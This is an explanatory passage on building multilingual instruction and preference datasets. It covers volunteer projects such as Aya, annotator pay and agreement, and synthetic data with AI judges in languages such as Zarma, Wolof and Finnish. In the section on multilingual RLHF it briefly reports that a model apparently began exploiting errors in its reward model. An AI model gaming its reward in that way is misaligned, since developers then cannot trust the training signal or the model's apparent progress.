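Halfway through the project, the organisers introduced a ranking on a public leaderboard that combined quantity with these ratings:

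score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of edits a person made, and Q is the average rating of those edits. C is the number of pairs the person wrote from scratch, and T₊ / T is the share of their reviewed pairs that other contributors approved. Someone with 200 edits averaging 4.5 and 100 new pairs, with 80% of the reviewed pairs approved, would score 1.5 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 380. If the edits averaged only 3, they would add nothing and the score would fall to 80, so a person could no longer rise in the ranking by making hundreds of pointless changes.

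Contributors produced more pairs and longer answers after the change. Longer pairs also received slightly more approval (correlation 0.27). This is weak evidence that longer answers are better, because the organisers had asked for fuller answers and reviewers may have been applying that rule.

### How many people made Aya?

Two papers on Aya describe its contributors differently. Singh and colleagues, in the dataset's own paper, count 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and call the contributors fluent. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) gives the same number of people but 110 countries, and calls them native speakers. Neither paper explains the difference in the number of countries.

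Cohere For AI's *The Aya Movement at a glance* mentions both "over 3,000 independent researchers" and 2,997 contributors. Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024) reported 3,000 researchers. The larger figures are probably 2,997 rounded up, though they may include people who helped without registering on the platform.

About half of the registered users seem to have written or edited the published pairs. The data card, a description that Singh and colleagues published with the dataset, lists demographic records for 1,456 annotators. This is consistent with their average of 24.75 annotators for each of the 65 languages, which makes about 1,609 in total if a person counts once for each language they worked in. The remaining registered users may have contributed nothing, or only work that the team left out, since it dropped any language with fewer than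 50 contributions.

### A few people, a few languages

Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, has 14,597 pairs in Aya, while Kurdish has 79. The organisers had aimed to cover 14 African languages and 42 European ones, but Africa produced 27.4% of all contributions, while Europe, Latin America and the remaining regions together produced 13.8%.

Local organisers probably explain some of the difference. Aya had 84 "language ambassadors", who had to be native speakers and whose job was to find volunteers and keep them involved. The Malagasy ambassador planned to use the data in voice-to-text apps for people who cannot read. Outside events also mattered, since the Burmese team began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar.

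Contributions within a language were also uneven. Half the languages had 15 annotators or fewer. In 12 languages, at most five people produced everything. In Zulu and Sindhi, one person did all the writing and editing, so there was nobody else to review the work. A model that learns Zulu from this data is imitating one person's vocabulary, interests and idea of a good answer.

One person's misunderstanding can also affect a large share of the data. A contributor working in English, Somali and Arabic submitted 3,684 entries in which the prompt was an extract from a text and the response was the text that followed. Without an instruction, such entries only teach a model to continue text, as a base model already does. Adding a line such as "Complete the following extract" would have made them usable. Checking each contributor's first 20 pairs would probably have caught the problem.

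Developers who use Aya can limit the influence of its busiest contributors, because each pair includes an anonymous code for the person who submitted it. They could, for example, take no more than 200 pairs from anyone, though this can't add a second contributor in Zulu.

### Judging content and language separately

For each HelpSteer3 comparison, judges chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both responses as invalid. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. They also had to explain each choice in 10 to 50 words of English, which let the NVIDIA team inspect judgements in languages its members don't speak. But this requirement probably excludes people who speak little English, who may most need an assistant in their own language.

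Each HelpSteer3 verdict covers the whole response, so it doesn't show whether the judge based it on the content or the language. If one Hausa response gives the correct dose of a medicine in stilted sentences and another gives a dangerous dose in natural Hausa, a sensible judge will prefer the first. A reward model trained on that choice learns to favour the stilted sentences along with the correct dose.

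Asking separate questions about content and language solves this. The judge can mark the correct response as better on content and the other as better on language, and the developer decides how much weight to give each. The Basque arena used separate questions like these.

Overall preferences may also contain little information about language. If differences in content decide eight in ten comparisons, language could have decided only about 2,000 of 10,000 overall preferences. Asking annotators about language separately provides a language judgement for all 10,000.

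Different people can then answer each question; for example, a nurse can check the dose while a good editor judges the prose. Samuel and colleagues gave their fluency judges a list of specific problems to look for, such as splitting "kaffekopp" (coffee cup) into two words or writing "gjøre en forskjell", a literal translation of "make a difference". They also told the judges to ignore formatting unless it made the text harder to read.

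### Measuring agreement

If two judges rate the same responses, a project can measure how consistent their judgements are. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which they agree, but people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each prefer response A half the time. If they chose at random, they would agree on 50% of pairs. If they agree on 80%, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. κ is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

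For verdicts on a scale, Wang and colleagues used a weighted version that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two steps counts four times as much as a gap of one. Agreement among the multilingual judges was 0.857, slightly below the 0.896 for general English requests. Both figures are high, but the team calculated them after removing the judgements that fitted worst.

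The filter keeps the three verdicts closest to each other. Suppose the verdicts are numbered from −3 to 3, with negative numbers favouring Response 1. If five judges give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, the team keeps 1, 2 and 3, averages them to 2 and records that Response 2 is better. The filter discards the verdicts of the two judges who preferred Response 1.

Agreement figures can help a developer decide how many judges to pay for. Suppose each judge is right with probability p = 0.832, the rate at which individual Norwegian judges agreed with the consensus. If they make mistakes independently, the majority of three will be right with probability

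p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.92

Five judges would raise this to 0.96, so the third judge adds much more than the fourth and fifth. Extra judges help only with random mistakes, not with a bias they all share.

Low agreement may mean that the instructions are vague. *Better pay, clearer guidance*, a commentary on data workers, contrasts instructions based on rules with those based on broader standards. It argues that clearer instructions and higher pay benefit developers because better annotation can improve their systems. The Norwegian guidelines included both a rule, to mark down any answer in another language, and a standard, "It should look like a text written by a native speaker." If judges still disagree after discussing a sample together, the disagreement is more likely to reflect real differences in judgment.

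### What annotators earn

Advertised pay varies widely by language and country. Outlier offers up to $30 an hour to people in Finland (*Fluent in Finnish?*) and up to $7.50 to people in Indonesia (*Earn Up to $7.50/hr Speaking Indonesian*). It asks both groups to be able to read, write and evaluate text fluently. The Mandarin advertisement offers up to $20, and Outlier advertises an average of $25 for English in the United States. These pages are undated, and "up to" means many people may earn less.

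Actual earnings can be much lower, because workers often aren't paid for training and meetings. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a language worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour after counting all the unpaid time. A worker in the United States put the figure below $5 and one in Germany put it at $7, all under the local minimum wage. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both accounts could be true if the company counts only paid hours. The workers' figures are estimates by a few individuals, so they don't show how common such low earnings are.

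Some annotation centres pay even less. In 2023, Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported monthly salaries of about $200 to $300 at Indian firms. Most of that work was simpler than writing or judging an assistant's answers.

Safety work can also be distressing. In court documents seen by AFP, people suing Scale AI said they had to talk to a chatbot about topics such as how to commit suicide or poison someone. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but said it warns workers about sensitive topics, lets them stop whenever they choose and offers mental-health support. A project that asks native speakers to write harmful prompts should budget for similar support in their language.

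### A budget for 10,000 comparisons

Each of the five Norwegian students took roughly 15 to 20 hours to judge 300 pairs, or 3 to 4 minutes per pair. At that pace, one judge would need about 500 to 670 hours for 10,000 comparisons. The total wages depend on the hourly rate and the number of judges per comparison:

| | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 500–670 | 1,500–2,000 | 2,500–3,330 |
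| Indonesian, at $7.50 an hour | $3,750–5,000 | $11,250–15,000 | $18,750–25,000 |
| Mandarin, at $20 an hour | $10,000–13,300 | $30,000–40,000 | $50,000–66,700 |
| Finnish, at $30 an hour | $15,000–20,000 | $45,000–60,000 | $75,000–100,000 |
| Norwegian, at 236 kroner an hour | 118,000–157,000 kr | 354,000–472,000 kr | 590,000–787,000 kr |

The Norwegian rate is what Samuel and colleagues paid their students, and the others are the top rates Outlier advertises. The table leaves out recruitment, training, software, payroll taxes and any fee for a company that manages the work.

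The actual pace could be faster or slower. Samuel and colleagues chose prompts with long reference answers, so ordinary responses might take less time to judge. But their judges assessed only fluency, and checking facts and writing an explanation for each verdict could easily double the time.

Outlier says most of its workers spend 5 to 10 hours a week on its projects. At that rate, one person would need 1 to 2.5 years to judge all the pairs. If 30 people shared the work and three of them judged each pair, each would work 50 to 67 hours and could finish in 5 to 13 weeks.

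A project with less money could have three people judge a random 1,000 pairs and one person judge each of the other 9,000. That makes 12,000 judgements instead of 30,000 and takes 600 to 800 hours. The shared pairs would still show how well the judges agree and whether one of them is careless. But there would be no other judges to outvote a mistake in the other 9,000.

### Careless work and pasted answers

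Rewards can encourage careless work, as the prizes in the Basque arena did. Aya gave certificates and clothing to people who reached 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions, which may have encouraged the same behaviour. A quality score made careless edits less useful for climbing Aya's leaderboard, but the project adopted it only halfway through.

Annotators can also paste in a language model's answer. The developer then pays a native speaker's wage for synthetic data mislabeled as native, and the fine-tuned model learns another model's phrasing. Aya and HelpSteer3 both banned pasting in model answers, but a ban is hard to enforce because a fluent machine answer may look like a good human one.

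A project can reduce the temptation by organising the work differently. Some Aya ambassadors held live sessions where volunteers wrote together, which makes pasting harder to hide. A project could also pay by the hour instead of by the answer, so that slow writers don't lose money. It could ask writers to explain a few of their choices. In the budget above, even spending generously on such checks would cost less than collecting the data again.

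### Documentation, licences and credit

A dataset should record the language variety of each prompt-response pair, who wrote the prompt, who wrote the response and whether either began as a translation, so that others can judge what the dataset contains. Aya's data card lists contributors' age range, gender, country, languages and dialects. Each pair has a label marking it as original or edited, but the label doesn't show whether an edited pair began as a machine translation or as another volunteer's work. A developer who wants to avoid translationese may therefore have to discard all the edited pairs. The platform also had no way to correct a pair filed under the wrong language.

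The licence determines who can use the data. Aya's Apache 2.0 licence and HelpSteer3-Preference's Creative Commons Attribution licence both allow commercial use. To keep their data free of legal restrictions, Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's responses in the ShareGPT conversations with text from models whose terms allowed this use. An annotator who secretly pastes in ChatGPT's answers could reintroduce those restrictions.

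Open licences help small teams that can't afford to collect their own data, but they also let large companies profit from unpaid work. If each Aya pair took five minutes, which is only a guess, the volunteers worked about 17,000 hours. Paying them the 30 Canadian dollars an hour that Cohere paid its professional editors would have cost about 510,000 Canadian dollars. Singh and colleagues report that the volunteers were motivated by community, identity and social justice, not money. But people who can afford to work for nothing are unlikely to represent all of a language's speakers.

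Crediting annotators costs less than paying them, but sending them gifts can be difficult. Samuel and colleagues thanked their five students by name in the paper but left their names out of the published judgements. Aya named its most active contributors in the dataset's documentation and posted gifts to committed volunteers. It could not get the gifts to people in Somalia, Yemen or Palestine, where sending a single T-shirt would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars.

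## Can synthetic data and AI judges replace native annotators?

Synthetic data can replace much of the writing that native annotators do, but the evidence that AI judges can replace their judgement is weaker. Most of these substitutes also still depend on native speakers, who may have written the text that the model learns to produce, corrected the examples that trained a filter, or checked the results.

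### Writing requests for existing text

Native speakers have already published millions of passages online, but few of these come with a request that they answer. A model can supply the request. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024), in *MURI*, did this in four steps, called reverse instructions:

1. Take a passage in the target language, such as a Persian article about Michel Foucault's concept of heterotopia.
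2. Translate it into English.
3. Ask a model that is strong in English what instruction the passage could answer. Here it wrote a request to explain the concept.
4. Translate that instruction into Persian and pair it with the original passage.

The English version of the passage is then no longer needed. The request is the only translated text in the pair, and the loss excludes it, so the model learns to produce the Persian author's own sentences. The team made 1.7 million pairs in 194 languages this way.

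Native speakers of 13 languages each rated 30 pairs of requests and passages on five-point scales. The requests averaged 4.65 for correct language. The human-written passages scored lower, at 4.41, partly because web pages include headers, footers and other clutter. The match between request and passage averaged 4.01, but only 2.86 in Korean. In Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, the translation system mixed in Standard German, and 53% of the requests did not read as requests. Most of the 13 languages are well represented online, so these ratings don't reliably indicate quality in the rest of the 194 languages.

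Indurthi and colleagues followed almost the same steps in Telugu, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish, but added a filter. Llama 3 70B wrote each English request and then scored how well it fitted the passage, and the team discarded pairs with low scores. About half of the million passages in each language survived. The team tuned Llama 3 8B on these pairs and compared it with versions tuned on templated and translated examples. This table shows word overlap with reference summaries of news articles, originally written in each language:

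| Training data | Telugu | Hindi | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template-generated | 19.6 | 36.4 | 17.8 | 26.8 |
| Translated | 18.4 | 35.9 | 18.4 | 25.9 |
| Native text with generated requests | 24.3 | 39.5 | 22.6 | 29.5 |

The native text did best in every language, although the Telugu set was a fifth the size of the translated one. Half a million native passages may also have acted as continued pretraining, the step that helped most in Basque. The main tests were summarisation, translation and exam questions, so they do not show whether Telugu speakers would prefer how the model answers everyday requests.

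With reverse instructions, people don't have to write either the instruction or the answer, but the method needs existing text that resembles an answer. Wikipedia supplied 60% of the *MURI* passages. A model can learn to explain concepts from an encyclopedia, but not to hold a conversation. In 33 languages, the team found material for fewer than 1,000 examples. The method also assumes that a person wrote the passage, which is risky in languages where much of the web is machine-translated.

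In ten lower-resource languages, including Welsh and Lao, adding these pairs to translated examples raised accuracy on a classification test from 35.1% to 37.2%. Open-ended answers remained poor. A judge model preferred them to human-written ones only 3.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% without the pairs. Köksal and colleagues suspect that their older base model, mT5, limited the results.

### Drafting answers in Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde

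Where there is little text to reuse, a model can write the answers too. In *InstructLR*, Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) tried this in three West African languages, starting with Zarma, which has more than 6 million speakers. A small model wrote 50,000 instructions in French, which many Zarma speakers also use. Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated each one into Zarma and wrote an answer directly in Zarma. The team told Gemini to leave technical terms such as "photosynthesis" unchanged if Zarma had no common equivalent, so that it would not invent words.

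A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked every draft. For each one, a search system supplied relevant material from 3,000 clean Zarma sentences, 20 grammar rules and a set of glossaries. The check sorted the drafts into three groups:

| Result of the automatic check | Drafts | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No problem found | 42,902 (85.8%) | Accepted without human review |
| Problem found and corrected | 2,535 (5.1%) | Low-priority human review |
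| Problem found but not corrected | 4,563 (9.1%) | High-priority human review |

Five native-speaker volunteers reviewed the last two groups. Most of the high-priority drafts had fluency problems, and the others misused suffixes or tenses. Of the drafts the model had corrected, 78% needed no further change. The team estimates that the automatic check cut the cost of the dataset by 88% compared with full human annotation.

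People reviewed only the drafts that the checking model flagged, so any error it missed went into the training data. The reviewers checked grammar, spelling and fluency, but not facts.

Keita and colleagues then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the finished data and, for comparison, on machine translations of the same French seed instructions. Two native speakers of each language compared the models' answers to 500 prompts. They preferred the *InstructLR* model in 78.4% of cases in Zarma, 83.6% in Bambara and 80.8% in Fulfulde, with ties in another 8% to 9%. Its fluency ratings were at least a point higher out of five in every language, but the Zarma answers averaged only 2.9 for correctness.

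These margins are large and come from the right judges, but the comparison was with a weak alternative. The translations came from MADLAD-400, which the team chose because it was the only open system they knew of that covered all three languages. Gemini may write better Zarma than MADLAD-400 even when no one checks its drafts. The test prompts also came from the same process as the training data, and no model was trained on answers written by Zarma speakers. The method requires an existing model that can write passable text in the language.

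### Selecting better examples

Another way to save human effort is to keep only the best of a large translated dataset. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Method for Improving Multilingual Quality and Diversity of Instruction Fine-Tuning Datasets*, did this with Alpaca in 18 languages. Their method, M-DaQ, uses a small scoring model that turns an instruction and a response into lists of numbers, then measures the distance between them. The scoring model learned from pairs of responses, one that an expert had revised and one of lower quality, with the loss

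max(d_good − d_bad + ε, 0)

d_good is the distance from the instruction to the revised response, d_bad is the distance to the other response, and ε is the target gap between the two distances. If the distances are 0.8 and 1.0 and ε is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the bad response is at least 0.5 further from the instruction than the good one. M-DaQ then groups the instructions by meaning and picks high-scoring examples from each group, so the selected data is both varied and good.

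A judge model preferred the model tuned on the selected data to one tuned on all of Alpaca in 60% to 63% of comparisons, averaged over the 18 languages. Native-speaking experts compared the two models in six languages and preferred the one tuned on the selected data in 80% to 86% of cases. The two results cover different sets of languages, so they don't show that the judge underrated the improvement.

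The selection may explain only part of the improvement. The model tuned on all of Alpaca trained for ten times as many steps, and in a separate test Zhao and colleagues found that 1,000 unselected examples worked better than 10,000 or 52,000. A random sample the same size as the selected set might therefore also have beaten the full set.

M-DaQ also uses a lot of expert work. Its scoring model needed about 2,300 expert-revised examples per language, or roughly 41,000 in total. LIMA had only 1,000 examples, so a developer with 2,300 good Greek examples could also try training the assistant on them directly.

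### Making do with translations in Wolof and Finnish

Wolof has 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal, but Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange could collect only 13 million tokens of ordinary Wolof text for *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026). That was less than half a percent of what the Basque team had and too little for continued pretraining, so they relied on instruction tuning instead. They combined 182,000 translation exercises between French and Wolof, which contain authentic Wolof text, with about 220,000 examples translated into Wolof with Google Translate. They added English examples to preserve the model's ability to use other software.

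Before Google Translate was relied on, two native speakers rated 50 of its Wolof sentences. The average scores were 4.59 out of 5 for meaning and 4.78 for the quality of the Wolof. Preference tuning used about 234,000 comparisons, 98% of them in English and none in Wolof.

Twelve Wolof speakers then compared five models without knowing which was which. These are their arena-style scores:

| Model | Overall | Correctness | Wolof quality |
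|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1112 | 1104 | 1066 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1093 | 1082 | 1062 |
| Qwen3 8B, adapted to Wolof | 1051 | 1035 | 1058 |
| Oolel, an earlier Wolof model | 1002 | 994 | 1038 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 742 | 785 | 777 |

The adapted model wrote Wolof about as well as the commercial models but was less often correct. This is good evidence that a mixture of native and translated text can produce a usable assistant with little new writing. It does not show what native instructions would have added, since the team had none to compare after setting aside Aya's few thousand Wolof examples for testing.

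A Finnish team used even less human help. Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, started with Poro 34B, a base model that had seen 129 billion tokens of Finnish, and had it translate its own training data. This gave them 4,399 Finnish conversations and 6,037 preference pairs. They tested the models on instructions that a program can check, such as including a keyword:

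| Training data | Finnish instructions followed | Answers in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| English conversations only | 31.4% | 47.5% |
| Plus 10% of the Finnish ones | 32.7% | 90.0% |
| Plus all the Finnish ones | 34.5% | 95.7% |
| Then English preferences | 36.7% | 94.7% |
| Then Finnish preferences | 36.0% | 95.5% |
| Then both | 37.8% | 95.5% |

About 400 Finnish examples were enough to fix most of the wrong-language answers. The differences in accuracy are less certain. Accuracy with 20% of the Finnish data was 28.6%, lower than with no Finnish data, so changes of 2 or 3 points may be noise. The program could check for a keyword but not whether the sentence around it was good Finnish. The Finnish preference pairs also kept the judgments made on the English originals.

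### Preferences without human comparisons

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues showed in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) how models could generate preference data in 23 languages. They translated about 50,000 English prompts and got two answers to each. One was written in English by a model and then machine-translated. The other was written directly in the target language by a stronger multilingual model. A reward model then chose between them and rejected the translated answer 91% of the time.

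Training on these pairs should steer a model away from translationese, which Okapi's rankings of English translations could hardly do. But the two answers in each pair came from models of different ability, so the reward model may often have rejected an answer because it was weaker rather than because it was less natural.

Dang and colleagues used the data to train Aya 23 8B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the final judge. When they used reinforcement learning with English comparisons alone, the trained model beat the original in 46.4% of cases and lost in 38.9%, averaged across all 23 languages. A model trained on the same number of comparisons spread over five languages won 54.4% and lost 35.8%. This second model did just as well in the 18 languages that had no comparisons, so preference tuning carries over between languages much as instruction tuning does.

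More data did not always help. When the team used 230,000 prompts, the model got worse after half a pass through them. They suspect the model had started to exploit errors in the reward model, which may be more common in some languages than in others.

*CM-Align* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses English answers as a guide. A model answered each question 30 times in every language, and the English answer that agreed best with the other English answers became the reference. In each other language, the answer closest to this reference was labelled preferred and the furthest was labelled rejected. "Closest" meant having the same final number for mathematics, and the most similar meaning, as measured by another model, for general requests.

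The method works well when the right answer is the same everywhere. On translated school mathematics, it raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 58.8% to 65.1%. Choosing an answer by agreement among the English answers gave a correct one 91% of the time, compared with 81% for choosing at random. An older method that used translated English answers as the preferred ones lowered the score to 57.3%.

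The same rule could do harm when the right answer depends on culture. If most English answers said that 40 yuan is a good gift, *CM-Align* would choose the Chinese answer that agreed and reject the one that warned about the number four. Because it compares meaning, not wording, it can also prefer a stilted answer. The Norwegian method has a similar weakness, although its model's answers were already fluent.

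### Adapting with 100 comparisons

Instead of generating comparisons, a developer can try to need fewer of them. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, looked for a starting model that adapts quickly to a new language. Their training minimises

L_M(ω) = average over languages τ of L(ω − α∇L(ω; τ); τ)

Here ω is the model's parameters, L is the usual preference loss and α is the training step size. The method takes a trial step on comparisons in one language, then measures the loss on other comparisons in that language. It repeats this for several languages and adjusts the starting parameters to lower the loss measured after these steps. Ordinary multilingual training only optimizes the model's performance on all the languages at once.

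With 100 comparisons in the new language, the method improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the alternatives. The training languages did not have to be related to the new one. For French, a group that included Vietnamese and Arabic worked about as well as a group of Romance languages. But with 40,000 comparisons, ordinary multilingual training overtook the method on the larger of the two models, by 73.7% to 71.4% in French.

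If this result holds for human judgements, it would matter a great deal for small languages, because three people working at the Norwegian students' pace could each judge 100 pairs in 5 to 7 hours. But Lin and colleagues used preference data from Okapi, which contains ChatGPT's rankings, and used a reward model trained on the full preference data to determine which answers won. The experiment shows that a model can learn ChatGPT's rankings from few examples, but it didn't test whether 100 native judgements are enough to teach a model what speakers want.

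### How well do judge models agree with native speakers?

The most direct recent figures for a lower-resource language come from the Wolof project, where native speakers accepted 95% of the scores that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to 450 Wolof responses and 99% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Elsewhere, human agreement with AI judges ranged from close for GPT-4o's scores on cultural answers in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to weak for GPT-4.1's rankings of Thai answers.

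These studies measured different things, so they don't show which judge is best. Accepting a reasonable score is easier than arriving at the same one independently, and seeing the model's score may influence a person's judgment. Ranking several similar answers, as in the Thai study, is harder than telling a good answer from a bad one. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may agree with people more often.

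Even in Wolof, automatic tests and native speakers disagreed about which of two models was better. Oolel scored slightly higher than the adapted 8B model, by 0.31 to 0.28, on the automatic tests of Wolof generation, which combined judge scores with word overlap and other measures. The 12 Wolof speakers, who saw a smaller set of tasks, ranked the adapted model higher. Lecorvé and colleagues advise using the judge's scores to compare models, not as evidence on their own.

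Two models can agree because both prefer the same unnatural phrase, so their agreement can't replace checks by native speakers. The reward model that Dang and colleagues used agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.3% of comparisons across 23 languages, which shows only that the two models had similar preferences.

### When related models write and judge the data

A judge model is least useful when it has the same faults as the model that wrote the drafts. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 drafts contain an unnatural phrase. A judge that catches 80% of them leaves 1,000 in the data and accepts 92% of all drafts. A judge from the same model family as the writer, which learned the same phrase from similar text, might catch only 20%. Its higher acceptance rate of 98% would make the dataset look cleaner, even though 4,000 bad drafts remained.

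Several of these projects run this risk. Indurthi and colleagues used the same Llama model to write and score the requests, but this did less damage because the answers were native text that the model had not written. In *InstructLR*, one Gemini model checked Zarma text written by another, so the 85.8% acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality by itself. In the Wolof project, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored responses in a comparison that included its own.

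The problem can also affect the final evaluation. If the same judge rewards a style during training and scores the finished model, the score will rise as the model adopts that style, whether or not readers like it. A Greek test translated by one company's model favoured assistants trained on Greek written by models from the same family. Dang and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by using different models for training and evaluation. This helps, but models from different companies learn from much of the same web text and can share its errors.

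### Work that still needs native speakers

On this evidence, native speakers need to write answers where good examples are missing, such as letters, conversations and advice about customs that people seldom write down. For a language like Zarma, they also have to provide the clean sentences, grammar rules and glossaries that a checking model relies on. They do not need to write every request, translate mathematics problems or correct every draft.

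Native speakers also have to compare answers when culture or phrasing decides which is better. English answers cannot show which one to prefer in these cases, and judge models are not yet reliable enough to decide alone. Native speakers are also needed to decide which requests are harmful locally, since GPT-4 missed much of what they noticed.

Finally, people who did not help to build the system should compare the finished models and check a random sample of the training data, including examples that passed the automatic filter. Checking 200 accepted drafts would take one person about 10 to 13 hours at the Norwegian pace. If 10% of them contained errors, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a mostly sound dataset from one that needs another round of corrections.
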